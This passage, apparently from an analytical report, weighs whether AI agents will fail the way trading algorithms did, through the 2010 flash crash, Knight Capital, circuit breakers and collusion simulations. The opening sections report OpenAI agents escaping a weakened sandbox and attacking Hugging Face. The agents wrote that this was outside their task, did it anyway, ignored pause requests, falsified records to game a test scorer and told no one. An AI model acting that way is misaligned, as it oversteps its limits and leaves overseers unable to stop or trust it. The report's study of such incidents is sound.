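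Kate Klonick, a law professor, reads the event differently. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), she argues that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards and misconfigured its own containment, then described the result in a way that advertised how powerful its models were. She quotes the security expert Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Marcus Hutchins, another security expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement was more public relations than apology.

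Klonick worries that lawmakers will write rules for runaway machines when, in her view, the problem is careless companies. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their tests, and liability for harm to outsiders.

Klonick wrote on 29 July, four weeks before the detailed reports, and much of what came out later supports her. OpenAI's staff let the run continue on 27 June. The company gave many sandboxes the same credentials, and it did not use chain-of-thought monitoring on these tests, although it already did on much of its other work. OpenAI estimates that the expanded monitoring it had in place by late August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Willison (2026) wondered in July how OpenAI could have failed to notice. Part of the answer is that people noticed the activity more than once but did not grasp how serious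 it was. Hugging Face had weaknesses too. A commentary that Willison discusses points out that its business is running other people's models and code, so it offers an attacker many more openings than most companies do.

The charge of hype looks weaker than it did in July, because a company that wanted an advertisement would be unlikely to have published the decision of 27 June. OpenAI was also under pressure to say more. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, at first thanked OpenAI and called the attack "mind-blowing", but by 25 July he was asking for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports.

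Klonick's conclusion that the models got out "because someone left the door open" does not fit the later evidence well. OpenAI closed one escape route on 5 July, and the agents had found another by 8 July. Bad security also does not explain why hundreds of agents recognised that an attack was outside their task, carried it out anyway and never told anyone. A better sandbox would have kept Hugging Face safe, but the agents inside it would presumably still have looked for a way out. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained at the time that few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied, and it was right on this point.

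The evidence gives less support to the rest of Cotra's argument. The agents were pursuing a test score, and they misread how to get it. They got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Cotra accepts that they were not trying very hard to hide from people or to plan for the long term, but replies that they easily could have if they had been thinking about human investigators instead of the scorer. It is plausible that they had the ability, since people might rely on the same records the agents learned to falsify. It is much less clear that agents would acquire the aim of hiding from people. Training had rewarded these models for getting past automatic graders, and nobody has shown that it also gave them the aim of surviving an investigation.

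Cotra's estimate also assumes that the next change will be in the same direction as the last one. GPT-6 Astra behaved much better in OpenAI's test with planted answers, which is weak evidence that the tendency to attack can fall while ability rises. Her forecast about hidden groups of agents concerns ability, and she may well be right about that. The six months she gave end at the end of February 2027.

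## What trading algorithms did to markets and the rules that followed

Trading programs caused sudden, expensive accidents long before companies used AI agents, and market regulators have had 16 years to work out how to prevent these accidents.

The order book on an electronic exchange lists all unaccepted offers to buy or sell, with the best prices first. Someone who wants to sell immediately takes the highest offers to buy, and a large enough sale uses those up and has to accept lower and lower prices. A market maker offers both to buy and to sell, earning the small gap between the two prices while trying not to hold much of anything for long. An execution algorithm splits a large order into many small ones and sends them out over time, so that the order does not use up the offers in the book all at once.

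### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of its summary. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt that day. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the buy orders waiting for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

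At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The regulators did not name the company, but a New York Times article quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010) identifies it as Waddell & Reed, which was using an algorithm from Barclays Capital. The firm set the algorithm to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the firm had traded partly by hand and used algorithms that took account of price and time, and it had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

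1. From 2:32, high-frequency traders (firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second) were among the first buyers, and built up about 3,300 contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought, and sold matching shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.
2. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. Trading volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster. The E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes.
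3. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and resold contracts among themselves, trading more than 27,000. The buy orders left in the book fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.
4. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds.
5. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered. The algorithm went on selling until about 2:51.

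The algorithm's settings made sense only if high volume meant that the market could absorb more selling, which was not the case in those 14 seconds. The high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Because the algorithm was set to sell 9% of volume, those trades required it to sell about 2,400 more contracts.

The exchange's safeguard pauses trading when a chain of orders would move the E-mini's price too far, which in 2010 meant more than 6 index points, a little over half a percent. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade takes place until an auction sets a new starting price.

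The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in the roughly six minutes afterwards, while prices were rising. The market absorbed these easily once buyers had returned. This suggests the sale was dangerous mainly because so few buyers were left when it began.

The second crisis was in shares. Many market makers had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could look at what was happening. At about 2:45, many of these systems paused at once. Staff had to work out whether their data was wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been some disaster they hadn't heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market altogether. Market makers had a duty to keep offers in the book at all times, and they met it with "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that they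 never expected anyone to accept. When the real offers ran out, automatic orders were filled at the stub quotes, so some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 98% of the shares that changed hands did so at prices within 10% of their 2:40 level. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60% away from that level, and the exchanges cancelled all of these after the market closed. Traders complained about the 60% cut-off, because someone who had sold at 55% below the earlier price got nothing back. Nobody had known where the cut-off would be, which gave firms another reason to stay out of the market while prices were falling.

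### What the trading records show, and the rival explanations

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every completed E-mini trade during main market hours from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They identified accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts during those four days, and the market makers together never held more than 1,500. A sale of 75,000 contracts was far more than the two groups combined could take on.

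The main finding is that the high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices collapsed. On 6 May, as on ordinary days, they tended to buy in the same second as the price rose and sell in the same second as it fell. The market makers did change their pattern, although they kept the contracts they had bought until after the pause. So the high-frequency traders probably did not start the crash, but their usual trading did little to limit it, and their sale of 2,000 contracts coincided with a further fall.

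This study and the official report are not independent. The regulators based part of their report on an early version of the study, and all four of its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

Other researchers put less weight on the big sale. It could account for only about 9% of trading while it ran, and CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports Waddell & Reed's statement that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and did not intend to disrupt the market. Kirilenko and colleagues list several alternative explanations. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the seller only waited for buyers to come to it and never accepted existing offers to buy, which would make it hard to blame for pushing the price down. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which trade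 at once at the best price available. They argued that the link between the E-mini and a large fund that tracks the same index may have broken down, which would have kept away the arbitrageurs who normally buy whichever of the two is cheaper. David Easley and colleagues found signs, hours before the crash, that people supplying offers to the E-mini market were at unusual risk of losing to better-informed traders, which would give them a reason to withdraw.

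The manipulation theory concerns Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. US authorities charged him in 2015 with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The CFTC alleged that his program had kept up to about $200 million of sell orders in the E-mini book that day, at times more than a fifth of all the sell orders there. The records that Kirilenko and colleagues used contain only completed trades, so they could not have shown orders that a spoofer means to cancel before they trade. Sarao may have helped to make the market fragile, but he is a poor explanation for the last five minutes of the fall, because he switched his program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part.

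Most of these explanations are compatible. There is good evidence that the order book was already thin and that a very large sale then went through it unusually fast, but it is still hard to say how much each contributed.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The flash crash required many firms' programs to react to one another, but on 1 August 2012 a program at one firm, Knight Capital, did great damage almost on its own. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It had written software to take part in a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, which started that day.

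The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what went wrong. Knight's order router, which split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders, still contained a function called Power Peg that the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded so that it would stop when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's program and did not retest Power Peg. The new software, which Knight installed in stages from 27 July, reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers during the installation, and nobody checked the work.

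Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it. From 212 small customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and $3.15 billion of short positions. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had an early warning. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

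When the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Unmatched trades from several sources went into the same account, so staff could not quickly tell which program was responsible. The screen they used to monitor the firm's positions did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

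Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. The old code was still on those servers, so new orders set off Power Peg there as well.

According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented this. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that fault but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

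### The rules and how each one works

Regulators now require several kinds of control, which act at different points.

| Control | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits under the US Market Access Rule | An order breaks a preset limit on price or size, looks like a duplicate, or would take the firm or customer over its total limit | The broker's system rejects the order before it reaches the exchange |
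| Price bands for a single US stock | The price reaches the edge of a band around its recent average, typically 5% either way for large companies | No trade can take place outside the band, and if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes |
| US market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes at the first two levels and for the rest of the day at 20% |
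| European kill function | The firm decides to use it | The firm cancels any or all of its orders that have not yet traded |

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011, so it was in force when Knight failed. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate the rule requires, but because of a drafting error it said only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight had many controls on orders before they reached its router, but hardly any on the orders the router sent out. It paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

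The price bands replaced a cruder rule. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares paused for five minutes if the price had moved 10% in the previous five. The pause came only after the wild trades had happened, and a slower move could avoid triggering it. Bands block wild trades before they happen. If a share has been trading at $40 and its band runs from $38 to $42, no computer can sell it for a penny. We can tell that this part works without market data because the rule itself prevents trades outside the band.

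Market-wide halts existed before the flash crash, but the fall on 6 May 2010 was too small to trigger one. Regulators later lowered the thresholds and based them on the S&P 500 instead of the Dow Jones index, according to *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020) by IEX, a US stock exchange. The SEC says a fall of 7% or 13% now stops trading only if it comes before 3:25 p.m. At the low point in 2010, the main indices were roughly 9% below the previous close, so today's 7% threshold would have stopped the market, for about three times as long as the steepest part of the fall lasted.

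EU rules require any firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill function, and the UK has kept the requirement since leaving the EU. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys describes it as a duty to maintain an effective kill switch that withdraws unexecuted orders immediately. The switch cannot reverse completed trades, and it would have done little to limit Knight's losses unless the firm had also stopped the router from sending new orders.

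In February, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published guidance that deals more directly with the Knight problem (ESMA, 2026). Firms should set limits on the parent order, on each child order and on the child orders' running total, so that a program stuck in a loop hits a limit. European firms must have hard blocks, which a trader cannot override or get round by splitting the order into smaller pieces. Soft blocks, which are warnings that a trader can override, are optional but strongly recommended. A firm that uses another company's algorithm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

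### Whether halts calm a market

A halt gives people time to check their data and buyers time to return, but it also prevents anyone from selling until it ends. Suppose the S&P 500 is down 6.5% and an investor plans to sell if it falls further. If a halt at 7% would stop them from selling for 15 minutes, it is safer to sell now, and if enough investors think this way, their selling triggers the halt.

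Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled a market with a trading halt mathematically and found that prices become much more volatile as the market approaches the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Their analysis of market data supported the model. An earlier draft, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), found that a circuit breaker also tends to lower share prices.

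The best real test came in March 2020, when fear of the coronavirus set off four market-wide halts in ten days. There had been none since October 1997. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that, on average, prices steadied and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. It also found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of the magnet effect. The WFE represents the exchanges that operate the halts, so it has an interest in the answer. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought the falls did appear to accelerate towards the threshold, but it also quotes the New York Stock Exchange as saying that on three of the four days the market stayed near the 7% level for most of the remaining session. If the halts had caused a panic, prices would probably have fallen much further after trading resumed.

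This evidence is still weak both for and against the halts, because nobody can rerun those days without them. Some of the steep falls would have eased anyway. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Hui Chen asked whether the market needed to be paused so often during a major fundamental shock. In March 2020 investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less, and a pause could not change that. A pause is more likely to help when a misbehaving program has caused the price to fall, as in 2010.

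China's experience with circuit breakers was worse. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts of 4 and 7 January 2016 failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. A 5% fall halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. After the first halt, investors could sell only until the market fell another two percentage points, compared with six in the US. China suspended the system within days.

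Halting a single stock can also cause trouble when other prices depend on it. On 24 August 2015, US shares fell sharply at the opening. The S&P 500 did not reach the 7% threshold, but the price bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds, according to SEC staff. Most involved exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares. Market makers work out what such a fund is worth from the prices of the shares it holds, and many of those shares had paused or had not yet opened. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings, and some reopened only to pause again.

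This resembles the second crisis of 2010, when it was sensible for each market maker to pause, but their combined pauses emptied the order book. A pause seems to work best when it covers everything whose price depends on the paused asset. Single-stock pauses are still common when markets are under stress. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that over 28% of stocks listed on the two main US exchanges had at least one pause in March 2020, compared with 1.4% that January.

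### What supervisors have found recently

ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had controls, but ESMA found that practices often differed and were not always robust. It responded in February with non-binding guidance, which also tells firms to account for trading signals from newer AI methods, including systems that learn by trial and error, when they set their limits.

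The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) reports that all ten trading firms it covered had adequate pre-trade controls. Many checked orders on an internal server so that an order in breach could not leave the firm. Firms introduced new algorithms slowly, often starting with small pilot trades. These are good signs, but the review relied mostly on documents, data and meetings, which are better evidence that a control exists than of how it will perform in a crisis.

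The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls. In some firms nobody had written down who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff poorly understood how they worked. Some firms tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) also reports that the regulator required formal attestations from two of the ten firms. Thirteen years after Knight's technician missed a server, a few firms still had outdated or unclear procedures for testing and installing algorithms.

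## Trading programs that learn for themselves

The programs behind the accidents of 2010 and 2012 followed rules that people had written, such as Waddell & Reed's instruction to sell at a fixed share of trading volume. The developer of a learning program instead decides what it can observe, which orders it can place and how to count profit, and the program learns by trial and error which orders make money. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum in Sintra, Itay Goldstein argues that such programs develop strategies their users would not have imagined.

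Much of the research uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from taking that action in that situation. After each action, the program updates one cell:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit just earned + *δ* × best estimate in the new situation)

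Here *α* sets how much weight the latest result gets, and *δ* sets how much future profits count. Suppose a cell holds 6, the program earns 0.3, and the highest value in the new situation is 6.5. With *α* = 0.15 and *δ* = 0.95, the cell's value rises to about 6.07. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random in case another is better.

### Two sellers that learned not to compete

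Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two such programs in a simulated market. Each sold one of two similar products, could choose among 15 prices, and was designed to maximise only its own profit. It stored only the two prices from the previous period, so its table had 3,375 cells, one for each price in each of 225 possible situations. It had no prior information about the market and could not communicate with its rival. Both programs chose prices at random at first, then did so less often over time. A session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods in a row, and the researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

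The researchers measured how far profits rose from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%). Profits rose 70% to 90% of the way, depending on the learning settings, and 85% in the setting the researchers studied most closely.

High prices could mean that the programs had learned to collude, or only that they had failed to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. To find out which, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. For example, where both had settled on a price of 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 (each unit cost 1 to make). In more than 95% of cases, the undercutting program lost more in the price war than it had gained by undercutting.

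The programs also competed when *δ* was only 0.35, so low that a future price war hardly mattered. The profit gain fell to 16%, and the coarse grid of prices could account for most of that. Adding competitors reduced collusion but did not end it. The gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

### Speculators that hold back

Traders in a financial market can do the equivalent of charging a high price by trading less than their information justifies. Suppose two speculators learn that a share is worth £12 more than its current price. Every share they order raises the price by a penny, and both pay the final price.

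| | A orders | B orders | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 | 400 | £8.00 | £1,600 | £1,600 |
| Both hold back | 300 | 300 | £6.00 | £1,800 | £1,800 |
| A cheats | 450 | 300 | £7.50 | £2,025 | £1,350 |

Both speculators do better if both hold back, but each is then tempted to order more. Ordinary investors do worse when the speculators hold back, because the price stays further from what the share is worth.

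Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market like this with two Q-learning speculators. A "noise trader" placed random orders unrelated to the asset's value, other investors ignored news about it, and a market maker set the price without knowing who had placed which orders. The speculators learned to hold back in one of two ways, depending mainly on how much random trading there was.

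When there was little noise, the programs learned to sustain collusion through the threat of punishment. Each program could see the previous period's price and the asset's true value, so an unusually large price move suggested that one of them had ordered too much. After such a move, both programs traded aggressively for a period or two, which reduced everyone's profits. The researchers tested this by adding an unexpected random order. When it was about 0.25% of the size of a speculator's typical order, the programs did not react on average. At 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, they responded about equally strongly, although neither program had caused the price move. When the researchers hid past prices from the programs, the collusion disappeared.

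In this setting, profits were about 10% higher than under competition, which is about 75% of the increase a perfect cartel would achieve. The increase is small because even a perfect cartel of two earns only an eighth more than two competitors, as in the table.

When there was a lot of noise, the programs could not tell cheating from chance. They still held back, but because of a flaw in how they learned. If a program places a large order and has bad luck, it records a low estimate of what such orders earn. It then avoids them, so the estimate stays too low. If it has good luck, it keeps placing large orders until ordinary results bring the estimate back down. Bad luck therefore affects its behaviour for longer than good luck does. Large orders also have the most variable results, so the programs tend to discard them, even though they would earn more on average. Dou and colleagues call this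 "artificial stupidity", and the threats "artificial intelligence".

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the Wharton paper rules out agreement, communication and intent. The word seems defensible for the threats, since many economists define collusion by a scheme of reward and punishment that keeps prices high. Brown has a better case on the learning flaw, where no program is deterring another. Calvano and colleagues also warn against treating a failure to find the best strategy as collusion, and expect firms to get rid of programs that do badly in this way.

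Dou and colleagues reply that no speculator would want to adopt a better algorithm, because rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. This is not very convincing, because a firm would have to give up an immediate gain for the sake of a group that cannot punish it. Still, whatever one calls the flaw, other investors would lose from it for as long as it lasted.

Collusion scores can also mislead. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tested two traders run by Qwen3-8B, a small language model, without step-by-step reasoning. They traded on their information about as aggressively in thin markets as in deep ones, where large orders have little effect on the price. On a scale where 0 means competition and 1 a perfect cartel, they scored −5.10 in the thinnest market and +1.37 in one four times as deep. Since their behaviour barely changed, the score mostly reflected the market.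 A better test is to force one program to deviate and watch how the others respond, as Calvano and colleagues did. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) takes up this test for learning programs that carry out large orders.

### Agents that plan, and bubbles

Traders who hold back make prices less informative, but they don't cause a crash. A newer paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), gives more reason to worry about crashes. It studies speculators with a planning module, which lets them anticipate how a trade now will change their opportunities later. Some other investors in this market buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

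When the asset's value rises, the speculators buy aggressively together. The trend-followers join in and push the price above what the asset is worth, and the speculators then sell to them. Goldstein (2026), in slides for the Sintra forum, says these episodes end in a crash-like reversal. Nobody instructed the programs to do this, and they did not communicate with each other.

It is surprising that the planning agents can sustain this plan. Once a bubble is large, each speculator would like to sell before the others do. And if one of them spoils the plan early, so that no bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing it. The agents solved both problems by learning a more elaborate version of the price-triggered threats. They did so when trend-following was strong, and the trend-followers are assumed to keep following trends. Real ones who lost money every time might stop, or run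 out of money.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) summarises further work by Dou and others in which learning agents trading with imperfect information either rode bubbles together or failed to coordinate. Prices were more stable when the agents failed to coordinate.

Language models also trade very differently from one another. In simulations reported in *Machine Spirits* (2026), some models drove an asset's price to as much as 14.9 times its fundamental value, while others produced no full bubbles. Markets with five Qwen3-14B agents and one agent running on another model produced bubbles in every run.

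### Whether real traders would learn the same

The simulated programs learned slowly. At one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, or about eight years if shops changed their prices every five minutes. Dou and colleagues' speculators took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. Financial markets are much faster, and at a thousand trades a second this would take between about six hours and 19 months. But the simulated speculators learned the asset's true value after every trade, while a real trader may have to wait months for a company's results.

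Firms could save time by training their programs in simulations first. Calvano and colleagues tested how well this might work by pairing trained programs with new rivals. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what each program had learned applied only to its old rival. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to the old level.

Real markets also change while the programs are learning. When Calvano and colleagues let another firm enter and leave the simulated market at random, the profit gain fell below 60%, and undercutting was often profitable. They add that their analysis does not apply directly to financial markets, partly because traders usually have less power over prices than shops do.

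Real competitors also differ from one another. Dou and colleagues gave every speculator the same algorithm with the same settings, which they say helps collusion but is not strictly necessary for it. They call the study a qualitative proof of concept. Some of this sameness could arise in practice if many firms bought from a few suppliers, and its effects might then go beyond collusion. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market can work well even when individual traders are naive, if their errors are independent, but traders using the same model may all make the same error at once.

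There is very little field evidence on any of this. Goldstein explains that no data are available on which traders use which algorithms, so researchers cannot compare markets with and without learning programs. Dou and colleagues mention a remark by Gary Gensler, a former chair of the SEC, that machines in high-frequency trading already cooperate without human input, but his remark is not field data.

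Goldstein expects laboratory results to carry over well because AI agents, unlike human subjects, do not distinguish the laboratory from the real world. This is true of a Q-learning table but less true of language models, which can often recognise a test. In either case, the simulated market may differ from the real one in important ways. Authorities could take a more direct approach by obtaining firms' actual programs and testing them in a replica of the market, as Calvano and colleagues suggest for pricing software.

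### How far AI agents trade now, and what central banks say

Some learning programs are already in use. According to Dou and colleagues, the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on reinforcement learning. But professional firms seem to give their agents little freedom. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told the Sintra forum on 30 June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly (*Agents of change*, 2026). In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) similarly expects agents in the near term to work mainly as supervised assistants or within tight limits, with more autonomous trading only beginning to move beyond prototypes.

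Amateurs may be adopting AI agents faster. The brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading with them by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena (2026) in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. That figure does not show how much money the agents control or how often a person approves their trades. When Wang and Saxena added 400 agents to a simulated market, each imitating a language model that sells when prices fall, a crash the size of the one in 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. The agents made the crash worse because they all reacted in the same way, even though they had not learned to coordinate.

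This herding is the Bank of England's main concern about trading agents. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, and said it was working with other countries' authorities to test for herding. In June Breeden said the Bank was experimenting with simulations, with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. She also raised the possibility that agents might drift from their original goals, and asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch for faulty AI models.

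Breeden said that existing rules were "not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it is unrealistic to expect a human to check everything these agents do. In the Reuters report *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers calls this a potential shift, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. Breeden did not propose a specific rule.

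Goldstein wants regulators to change how they deal with collusion and manipulation. They usually look for evidence of communication or intent because they assume people can hardly coordinate without communicating or intending to, but learning programs might leave no such evidence. Goldstein, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote his paper as an invited academic, so it does not state the ECB's policy. It relies mainly on simulations that he helped to design. The simulations justify examining real trading programs more closely, but they cannot show how many of those programs have learned to collude.

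## Whether AI agents resemble trading algorithms

Trading is one of the few fields in which automatic systems have already gone wrong together, quickly and at great expense, so people who worry about AI agents often argue from it. Several writers have contributed parts of the argument, which runs like this:

1. Trading algorithms and AI agents both act faster than people can respond.
2. Both pursue a narrow measure without any wider judgement.
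3. When many similar systems react to one another, they produce results that nobody chose.
4. So AI agents will fail in the way that markets did.
5. So the remedies that worked in markets will work for AI agents.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, stress speed and similarity, and suggest enforced pauses like those in markets. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) treats the 2010 crash as a warning for markets in which AI agents trade with one another, and warns that a crash in such a market could spread to the ordinary economy. Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, list the crash among cases where programs that are safe on their own cause damage when they interact.

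Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* extends the comparison furthest, with a fictional disaster set in 2028. A bug at one internet company leads other firms' agents to move their work to rival providers. The rivals' agents treat the surge as an attack and lock customers out. Blackouts, traffic jams and wild trading follow.

Even if AI agents and trading algorithms are both fast, narrow and numerous, agents will fail as markets did only if they also share the conditions under which those properties caused a crash. The remedies used in markets relied heavily on the powers of an exchange, and they will work for agents only if the conditions that made them effective are also present.

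### Speed and noticing

Hammond and colleagues regard speed as the distinguishing feature of flash crashes. Competition pushes firms to use programs that trade much faster than their staff can follow, so people have little time to act when something goes wrong. In the 2010 flash crash, the steepest part of the fall took less than five minutes.

Agents that run on language models are usually slower than trading algorithms. Wang and Saxena timed one open-source trading design, in which several model-run "analysts" confer before each trade, at more than four minutes per decision. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet three days before they broke into Hugging Face, so a response that took a whole day would still have come before the break-in. OpenAI did not begin to stop them until eight days after it.

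A feedback loop can produce absurd results even more slowly. Chiodo and Müller recount the case of two booksellers whose programs set the price of a biology book on Amazon in 2011. One program set its price at 0.9963 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each daily round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9963 × 1.270589, or about 1.266, so it grew tenfold roughly every ten days and reached $23,698,655.93. If the product of the two multipliers had been below 1, the price would have fallen. Either seller could have checked the page and stopped the increases on any day for several weeks.

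Chiodo and Müller doubt human monitoring partly because people react slowly. They also give two reasons that a faster off switch would not address: people may be unable to see a problem developing, or may keep adjusting to it while it harms them.

Speed still matters in a market because other traders need time to absorb heavy selling. Wang and Saxena found that 400 simulated agents deepened a 9.2% crash to 17.3% when they decided every four minutes, and to 35.9% when they decided every minute.

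### Whether agents lack judgement

In 2010 Waddell & Reed's selling algorithm could not detect that buyers were disappearing. AI agents can often take this kind of information into account. Wang and Saxena showed three language models several hoaxes that had moved markets, including a false report that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013 and a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna kept its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about those two hoaxes, and in 307 of these replies it wrote that the news needed confirming.

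When Wang and Saxena changed "Barack Obama" to "the President" in the 2013 tweet, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 96% of its decisions. With the name restored, it sold in only 28%. Most of the replies in which it didn't sell identified the tweet as a hoax, so it was probably recalling the event instead of assessing the claim. All three models sold everything each time they were given a fake press release from 2000.

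The July intrusion is a more troubling case, because many of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then joined in. A trading algorithm fails when its rule leaves something out, but an agent can write down the reason it should stop and still carry on. The premise that agents lack wider judgement is therefore false as stated, though this is not very reassuring. Supervisors can at least read what the agents write, whereas Waddell & Reed's algorithm gave them nothing to read.

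### Many agents on a few models

As SEC chair, Gary Gensler predicted that people would look back on a future financial crisis and find that everyone had relied on one model or one data supplier. In *Selling Spirals*, Frazier (2024) contrasts this with the economist Tyler Cowen's expectation that the number of models will grow and make trading strategies more varied.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether different models behave differently. They gave seven language models 64 trading situations and recorded how much each one bought or sold. Any sensible trader buys when a share is priced below its true value, so they first removed the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value could explain. They then compared what was left, such as reactions to recent price movements or analysts' opinions.

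If the leftovers have variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ* between agents, the variance of their average across *N* agents is

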